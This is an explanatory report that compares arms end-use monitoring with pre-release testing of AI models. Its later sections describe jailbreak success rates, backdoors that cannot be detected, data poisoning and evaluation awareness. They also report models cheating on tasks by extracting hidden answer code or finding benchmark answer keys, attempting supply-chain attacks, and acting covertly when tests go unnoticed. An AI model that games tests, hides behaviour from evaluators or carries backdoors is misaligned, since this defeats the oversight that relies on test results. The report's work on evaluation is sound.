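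Even good evidence about use helps little if the agreement is vague. Where an agreement sets no limits, the law allows uses as broad as internal security and legitimate self-defence. In one case GAO reviewed, DSCA had reported that a recipient might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided there was no violation because the sale document had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and it told the embassy to get them clarified. An auditor would have the same trouble with a contract that let a ministry use its AI agent for "administrative work". Someone has to write down the permitted uses before handover, in enough detail for a later observer to recognise a breach.

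### What became of 158 incidents

In February 2025, DSCA's list of possible violations contained 158 incidents. State Department officials, who are responsible for investigating them, told GAO that they hear of incidents mainly through the embassies' monitoring. But 12 of the 158 came from news or social media, including CNN and X, and recipients reported another 15, which involved lost items, storage problems and modifications. DSCA found four on compliance visits, and two came through intelligence channels.

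The list is a poor guide to which countries break their agreements most often. Some recipients are more willing than others to report their own failures, so an honest country may appear on it more often than a careless one. The State Department has not told embassy officials which incidents to report, so they use their own judgement. Officials in four countries said that if they found a storage door without the required lock, they might help the recipient fix it before reporting anything. A Defense Department official said some embassy officials may not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the host country. GAO also found three incidents that were reported directly to the State Department and never added to the list.

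The investigations have also settled little. Of the 158 incidents, 53 were still open, and the State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. The other 105 were closed, but the list recorded a clear finding for only 32. In one incident from April 2022, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list included the missile's serial number, which can be checked against yearly inventories. The case was closed in 2024, and the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it.

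Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. In one, the recipient had failed to secure American equipment properly. The other two were transfer violations in the same country, where a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles. None was a purpose violation, as one would expect from a system that mainly looks for missing equipment, but three cases are too few to show much.

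A confirmed violation can have consequences. After one transfer violation, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars planned for it. But officials deciding on a new sale can't consider a violation that nobody has recorded. GAO examined 12 selected incidents and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while investigations were under way. The State Department could document its findings or actions for only two of the 12. The department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting deadlines for investigations and recording their results, but GAO still listed all six as open in April 2026.

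### Blue Lantern's unfavorable cases

Blue Lantern does publish a failure rate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm, summarises the State Department's annual report for fiscal 2025, when officials closed more than 350 cases and found 27% of them unfavorable. The leading reasons were:

| Reason | Cases in fiscal 2025 | Cases in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 | 32 |
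| Derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party | 29 | 27 |
| Unable to confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 20 | 10 |
| Unable to confirm that the foreign party exists | 9 | 1 |
| No secure storage | 5 | 11 |

The 2025 figures add up to 118, while 27% of 350 is about 95, so some cases must have had more than one reason. None of these reasons proves that weapons were diverted. A company that refuses to answer questions may be hiding a diversion, or it may just resent the questions. The 27% also includes checks made before a licence or before shipment, when an unfavorable result may have stopped a bad sale, so it is not the share of delivered weapons that buyers misused.

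Officials target these checks, much as the Commerce Department does, so the figure is also not the failure rate for American arms exports as a whole. They use a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks. In 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches with the list and began checks on just over 390 licences or applications.

The choice of cases can even distort comparisons between years. Suppose that the 300 most suspicious cases include 100 with problems, and the next 90 include nine. If officials check only the first 300, the failure rate is 33%. If they have enough staff to check all 390, the rate falls to 28%, although no buyer has behaved better. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems* reports an unfavorable share of more than a third for fiscal 2024. Because officials began about 100 more checks in 2025 than in 2024, some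 of the fall to 27% may have come from checking less suspicious cases.

The regional figures are even less reliable. In South and Central Asia the unfavorable share rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks in 2025, or about 16, so a handful of cases could explain the whole change.

### When the recipient does the counting

Inspectors often can't reach weapons during a war, when the recipient is using them most. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed while thousands of weapons that required enhanced monitoring went to Ukraine. By October, American officials had resumed limited inventories inside the country. In December, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency changed its manual to let recipients in war zones count weapons themselves and report the results. Ukrainian forces now send quarterly lists of serial numbers,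 which American officials compare with their database.

According to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), the share of monitored items overdue for an inventory fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024. An item is overdue if nobody has inventoried it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of its last inventory.

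Part of the improvement came from updating the records. When Ukraine reported an item as lost, destroyed or fired, American officials took it off the overdue list. Many of the weapons that arrived in 2022 never appeared in any quarterly report. The inspector general thought that Ukrainian forces had probably fired or lost them before Ukraine had a formal system for recording this by serial number. That guess is reasonable given how heavy the fighting was, but an inspector can't confirm it by visiting a depot now.

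The lists also contained mistakes. Ukraine had recorded 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, then found in a later inventory that it still had them. Comparing lists from different quarters exposed these errors, which did no obvious harm. It would be much harder to catch an officer who sold a missile and recorded it as fired, because his unit's later lists would agree with the false entry.

The database also had no inventory information for 30% of the monitored items that other governments had passed on to Ukraine. The State Department had approved these transfers, but often nobody told the officials who kept the database.

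Monitoring fell behind in Israel too. As of November 2024, officials were up to date with only 44% of the sensitive items available for inspection, according to an inspector general cited by the Dayton Daily News. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in the country.

### Visits by European governments

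European governments make far fewer visits. Bromley and colleagues found that by 2022 at least 13 countries, including the United States, had inspected exported arms abroad or had rules allowing them to. Germany and Switzerland each typically made five to ten visits a year, with one or two officials to organise them. GRIP (2021), a Belgian peace research institute, reported that most EU countries attach end-user certificates to their export licences but few check whether buyers keep to them. The EU has made some visits in Ukraine and plans others in Somalia, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade.

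These visits, sometimes made several years after delivery, also concentrate on confirming that the stated end user still has the weapons (SIPRI 2020). Most governments limit the visits to small arms and certain complete weapons, and to riskier buyers. Sweden, for example, covers five categories of light weapons and exempts 39 partner countries. Components are much harder to track because a factory may build them into a larger weapon and export it.

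The buyer has to consent twice, first to a clause allowing inspections, usually in the end-user certificate, and later to the visit itself. A government that wants the weapons has good reason to accept the clause, but it may feel differently when foreign officials ask to enter its barracks. Some governments see the visits as an affront to their sovereignty or a sign of distrust. Others have laws restricting who may enter military sites, or have already spread the weapons among many units. Exporters try to make the visits easier to accept. Spain's clause commits the buyer to "cooperate jointly" with Spanish officials, and Switzerland sometimes asks the buyer to gather the weapons in a few places.

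Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, surveyed documented diversions and found that most happened after shipment, when a licence check could no longer catch them. This is a reason to inspect after delivery, although some governments doubt that the visits are worth the trouble, since a buyer can pass on the weapons the day after the inspectors leave.

GRIP argues that inspections can also deter diversion. A buyer who expects a visit knows it may have to explain a missing rifle. But with only five to ten visits a year, most buyers of German or Swiss arms can probably expect none. Any deterrent effect is therefore likely to depend on visiting the riskiest buyers. The effect is also hard to measure, because there is no record of the diversions it prevents.

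The case for better storage is easier to make, because an inspector can see a weak door and help the recipient replace it. Bromley and colleagues report that Switzerland sometimes works with a buyer to improve storage instead of refusing further licences, and that Germany has suggested offering training after a visit. SIPRI's *Post-shipment on-site inspections and stockpile management assistance* (2022) recommends using experts who already help countries look after their weapons. This help remains useful after the inspectors leave, though some buyers may see formal storage conditions as a further intrusion.

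Visits also give the exporter evidence for its next licensing decision, even when they go badly. In February 2025, Jordan did not let Swiss inspectors see certain weapons, and the inspectors could find no trace of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. Swiss officials learned more from the refusal about how Jordan treats its promises than they could have from its signature, though the refusal doesn't prove that Jordan diverted anything. Switzerland may make fewer such visits in future because its parliament has relaxed the law so that buyers will not always have to promise to keep the weapons. Without that promise, Switzerland would lose the right to inspect. Opponents have gathered 75,000 signatures to force a national vote on the change.

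## What can tests before release establish about an AI model?

Pre-release evaluations consist largely of giving an AI model tasks and watching the results. Testers have to work this way because a model's files look much the same whether or not it can break into a bank's computers, whereas an arms inspector can open a crate and see whether it holds a missile.

The trials can measure three things. Capability is what a model can do when somebody tries to get the most out of it. Safeguards are meant to stop the model from doing some of those things for the wrong person, and a safeguard test checks whether a user can get past them. Propensity is what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The ministry's agent might be capable of writing malware but reliably refuse when a clerk asks for it, and still occasionally delete a colleague's files because that is the quickest way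 to finish a job. A tester who checked only its refusals would miss the deletions.

### How testers measure each one

In a capability test, testers give the model a task with a clear outcome and the tools to attempt it, then count how often it succeeds. In an example from September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short hacking exercises. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85%. On evading detection, the two were nearly level at 52% and 51%.

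A score of 100% may only mean that the exercises have become too easy. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as measuring whether a model can build a complete attack from a given flaw. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the older ones in training. Either way, anyone who saw only the first score would overestimate how well the model can exploit newly discovered flaws.

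Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and connected tools. Any competent laboratory can measure an AI chip's top speed, but a model has no comparable figure because somebody may later write a better prompt or connect a better tool.

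Safeguard testers act as the users the developer wants to stop. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, and that Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also has its staff and outsiders look for new jailbreaks, fixes the weaknesses they find, and reruns the old jailbreaks on each new model. The reruns show whether known jailbreaks work again, but they can't reveal ones that nobody has found yet.

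The 91.5% is the share of test prompts the model refused, but a determined user can keep trying. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Under the same assumption, at least one of ten would work against Sol more than 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the next. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Still, the model is less likely to keep out a persistent attacker than to refuse a single test prompt.

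Propensity testers give a model ordinary work in a setting where it could misbehave, then review what it did. Before Sol's release, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran it on a set of software tasks to measure its capability and learned a good deal about its propensities as well. METR looked for cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

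The cheating also made the capability measurement unreliable, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating. METR adds that a test's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate describes Sol under METR's instructions. A ministry that gave Sol different instructions might see more cheating or less.

Different testers can also form different impressions of the same model. OpenAI presents Astra as careful and good at respecting the limits of its task. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers found it sometimes exceeded those limits. Both accounts can be true of a model that usually stays within its limits. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave better than it would in use, which makes propensity results less reliable.

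Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards) and the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary. The passage on cheating is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

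### Why one success counts for more than many failures

A model that breaks into a test network once in twelve attempts can do so under the test conditions, even if it fails every later attempt. If a model fails all twelve times, the testers know only that it did not succeed with the tools, prompts and time it was given.

A failure to bring out an ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger when the testers' methods are more likely to work. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If their methods would bring out the ability 80% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 17%. If their methods would work 30% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 41%. Testers never know this success rate exactly, so they have to argue that they tried at least as hard as a real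 attacker would.

What a test can establish also depends on the number of attempts. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. At a 30% success rate, testers who stopped after two attempts would have had about an even chance of seeing no success. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version solved it in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still appear by luck about 37% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of improvement. The later version also solved a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A single success would have been enough to show that a model could solve it.

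The same imbalance affects tests of safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. One working jailbreak proves that a user can get past a safeguard, and one deleted file proves that an agent sometimes deletes files, but tests that find neither problem don't rule them out. Tests for dangerous behaviour are therefore more useful for giving a developer reasons to hold a model back than for showing that it is safe to release.

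### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how three OpenAI models performed on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to work through without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

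The medians in the table come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row show reliability as well as ability. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. But AISI used only one network, so the results are little evidence of what share of the world's company networks the model could break into.

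Sol's failures are harder to interpret. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting. If Sol also made twelve attempts, its record would be compatible with any success rate up to about 22%. And because AISI had not planted a route into the network, Sol's failures alone could have meant that none existed, but the other two models' successes ruled that out.

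GPT-6 Astra's history shows how a model's failure in a test can mislead. In September, Irregular reported that the capabilities it had observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had broken into Zero Energy, a network with many standard defences, in every completed run. The targets were different, so the findings don't contradict each other, and Irregular had reported only what it observed. But anyone who took the September result as a limit on the model would have badly underestimated it.

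OpenAI was similarly careful before Astra's release. Its safety policy classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it did not take the lack of proof to mean that Astra was below it. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

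The test conditions affect what the result implies about real attacks. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense in a capability test because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect performance with safeguards on. An ordinary subscriber would meet refusals that the testers did not. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. The result is more relevant to approved security users, who get a version with fewer refusals, and to anyone who steals the weights and trains the model not to refuse.

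Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. In a typical run, defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 40 to notice GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score of 52% on Irregular's evasion exercises suggests that hiding was one of its weaker skills, although those exercises differed from this test.

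A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they were in much the same position as an intruder who already has a foothold in the network. The runs show that the models can get from a foothold to the rest of the network, but not whether they could have gained the foothold themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points, with and without a foothold, separately in the next version.

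Some differences from a real company could have made the test either easier or harder. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do, but their success rate against a company with alert defenders could be well below 100%.

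### How rare a failure can a clean test rule out?

A single success in testing is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. But a buyer who wants to know that an agent almost never leaks a document needs a very large number of trials, even if it leaks nothing in any of them.

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

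(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, all *n* tests would pass less than one time in twenty. The same calculation gives the limit of one in 215 for 642 clean export checks.

If a developer runs 100,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per 100,000. If the public has ten million conversations a day with the model, up to 300 a day could go wrong. The true number might also be zero, and the developer can't tell from the test. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure, which is as many conversations as the public has in three days.

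This also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they miss half, as they easily might when a long summary leaves something out, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The bound depends on two assumptions about the trials. One is that they are independent. Testers often write a few hundred or a few thousand scenarios and have software produce versions of each. If 100,000 trials consist of 1,000 scenarios in 100 versions, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials. The bound then rises to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day.

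The other assumption is that the trials resemble a random sample of real use. In the ministry's case, the rate of leaks depended on how many of its documents contained hidden instructions. If the test documents contained none, even a million clean trials would not show how the agent handles such instructions.

The second assumption fails completely when users search for failures. Suppose an odd phrase bypasses the model's safeguards, and ordinary users would type it once in a billion conversations. A test with 100,000 random conversations would almost certainly miss it. If someone then finds the phrase and posts it online, and it appears in one in a thousand of the next day's 10 million conversations, there will be 10,000 failures that day.

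Running more random trials does little to protect against people who deliberately look for ways around a model's safeguards, so testers need to look for them too. If a skilled team needs 500 hours to find a working jailbreak, the developer learns roughly how much effort an attack takes, but not how many attacks will happen. A team of testers is also small compared with the public. A bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5's safeguards became known within three days of the model's release.

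### The American testing framework

The US government now asks developers to let it test some AI models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed national security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Models that reach a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", companies that get it early.

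The government's tests cover AI models' hacking abilities, and companies can choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Trump's order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But days before the government finished the framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether it was truly voluntary as an open question. Companies had reason to question this after Fable was withdrawn.

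On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not release the text, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public knows the outline of the process from the order, but not what a model has to do to count as dangerous.

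Testing before release makes sense because the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model. Government testers may also know about attacks and defences that a company's own testers don't. Keeping the test tasks secret also helps, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would bring restrictions.

Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test. AISI tested its pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. But if the five months it took to build Zero Energy are typical, thirty days is too short to build a new test. The government will therefore need a stock of tests that current models can't pass. Zero Energy stayed difficult for models for much less time than AISI had expected.

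Critics object most to the secrecy of the government's AI review framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. The preview lets the big companies plan their launches around rules that newcomers have to guess. Leaving out open-source developers is also odd from a safety point of view, because developers that publish their weights are the least able to fix a problem afterwards.

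The Federation of American Scientists also objects to how much the process depends on one official. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from the developers and already have secure facilities. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. There are currently no public rules for choosing trusted partners, and the federation also wants NIST to publish criteria.

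The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test tasks than for the procedure. AISI published the number of runs, the state of the safeguards, the limits of the simulation and its own setup error, which help readers judge the result. If an American supplier tells the ministry only that its model has completed the federal review, the ministry can't tell how many attempts the testers made, how hard they tried, or whether the safeguards were on.

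## Can a system behave differently because it is being inspected?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software could detect a test. The software ran the full emissions controls in the laboratory and cut them back on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016.

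Researchers at West Virginia University came across the difference while measuring diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over set routes in California. They did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two dirtiest were Volkswagens. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The table gives average emissions in the same unit.

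| Where the car ran | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official test cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| San Francisco streets | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

On the road, car A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and car B 5 to 20 times, depending on the route, although both were well under the limit in the laboratory. The researchers could rule out the obvious explanations. In the laboratory, the portable equipment read 0.015 for car B and the laboratory's own system read 0.018, so instrument error did not explain the difference. None of the cars reported a fault. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Car C stayed fairly close to the limit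 except in the mountains, so most of these routes did not make such high emissions unavoidable for a diesel car.

Even so, Thompson and colleagues took the laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended. They suggested ordinary engineering causes, such as a catalyst too small for car B.

More laboratory testing would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings closely matched the official test procedure. If an inspector had repeated the procedure, the software would have detected it every time, and the results would have shown only how the car behaved under test conditions. Driving on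 ordinary roads revealed the difference because the software did not detect a test there.

The road figures still didn't show why the cars polluted more. Regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A week after announcing the violations, the EPA said it would add screening for such software to its routine checks.

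### Three ways to pass a test and fail in use

The supplier of an AI system can tune it to the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Knowing the usual style of the questions is enough. A supplier may also do this by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text, which can easily include real papers about AI testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models scored as safer on safety benchmarks after researchers trained them on invented documents about how evaluations are designed, though the models' reasoning never mentioned a test.

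Someone other than the supplier can also plant a backdoor in a model, so that it behaves differently only under conditions the attacker has chosen. The supplier may not know about the backdoor and may report test results in good faith.

Finally, a model may infer from the situation that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The model noticed that a question was oddly specific, guessed that it came from a benchmark, identified which one, then found the answer key and used it. Its score on such questions therefore partly measured its skill at finding answer keys.

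An investigator can search a supplier's emails and training records for evidence that it tuned the system for the inspection. If someone planted a backdoor, the supplier's records may show no sign of it. When a model recognises a test by itself, there may be no one to blame.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Suppose the ministry pays a contractor to train a classifier, a model that sorts letters into "urgent" and "ordinary". Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest contractor could deliver a classifier with a backdoor that the ministry could not practically detect. In cryptography, "undetectable" means that no program can, in a feasible amount of time, tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

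"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier from an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The proof relies on digital signatures, which let people prove that a message came from them. An inspector who could find the backdoor this way could also forge signatures, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

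Another version of the proof covers an inspector who has everything, including the model's design, weights and training data. It works only for certain training methods, which build a model from randomly chosen features. For those methods, it holds even if the ministry dictates the training algorithm and the data, and the contractor controls only the random numbers.

Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, which nobody has proved. They show that a skilled attacker can hide a backdoor, but they don't show that every backdoor is hidden that well. The full-access result also doesn't cover the way developers train large language models, so it leaves open whether someone with the weights of such a model could find a backdoor planted in it.

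Attackers can also plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these from the cryptographic backdoors in the theorem. Detectors are therefore more likely to find them, but a clean scan shows only that the detector found no backdoor of the kind it was built to detect.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and three other colleagues, shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without finding out whether there is one. The method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, and the urgency of letters from the public probably doesn't follow one.

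If the ministry can't rule out a backdoor by examining the classifier, it has to ask who trained the classifier, who could change the data and who supplied the random numbers. A digital fingerprint proves that the delivered files are the ones the supplier tested, but not that they were free of backdoors when the supplier took the fingerprint.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions it. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning, ask the model directly, or examine its internal activity.

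The UK's AI Security Institute used the first two methods in a study of whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the human colleague and simulated the results of the assistant's commands. The assistant had opportunities to do its work badly on purpose, for example when the research might change its own values.

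In these scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its full reasoning. These counts are best treated as a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also include passing remarks, as the models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if everything were real.

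Asking models directly whether a record comes from a test gives something closer to their maximum ability to recognize one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests. It used 20 versions of the question, four of them from an earlier study, and chose up to five for each model, because a question that works well on one model can be nearly useless on another.

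Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

These scores depend partly on which model wrote the records being judged. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use records written by all six. Every model rated the records written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Which model wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none. A developer could therefore make its model look more aware or less aware by changing which conversations it uses for comparison. The method also assumes that a model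 answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test, instead of asking it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found such signs on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Outside testers rarely get the access needed to look inside a model. An internal sign shows only that the model has detected something about its situation, which may not affect its behavior.

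The methods can give different results for the same model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

### Does recognising a test make the result invalid?

A model that can identify tests when asked may never consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work. If it does notice a test, it may not change its behaviour, and any change may not affect the claim the test was meant to support. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all twelve attempts, which shows that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the network as a simulation.

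Experiments give the best evidence on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, because researchers can add or remove that awareness and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did this with models trained not to act covertly. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less common when they introduced it. The training had reduced covert actions but also made the models more alert to tests, so some of the improvement may disappear in later use.

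*Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values biased their answers, provides similar evidence. When the researchers began each prompt with a note saying that it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost every model. But such a note is much more explicit than the clues in most tests, and without it most of the models showed little sign of being aware that they were being evaluated.

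*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that a stated suspicion of being tested made only a limited difference to how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. The researchers wrote the opening of the models' reasoning for them, so that they could compare the same model with and without that suspicion. The effect probably depends on the behaviour, because a model has more reason to hide a covert action in a test than to change its answer to a routine question.

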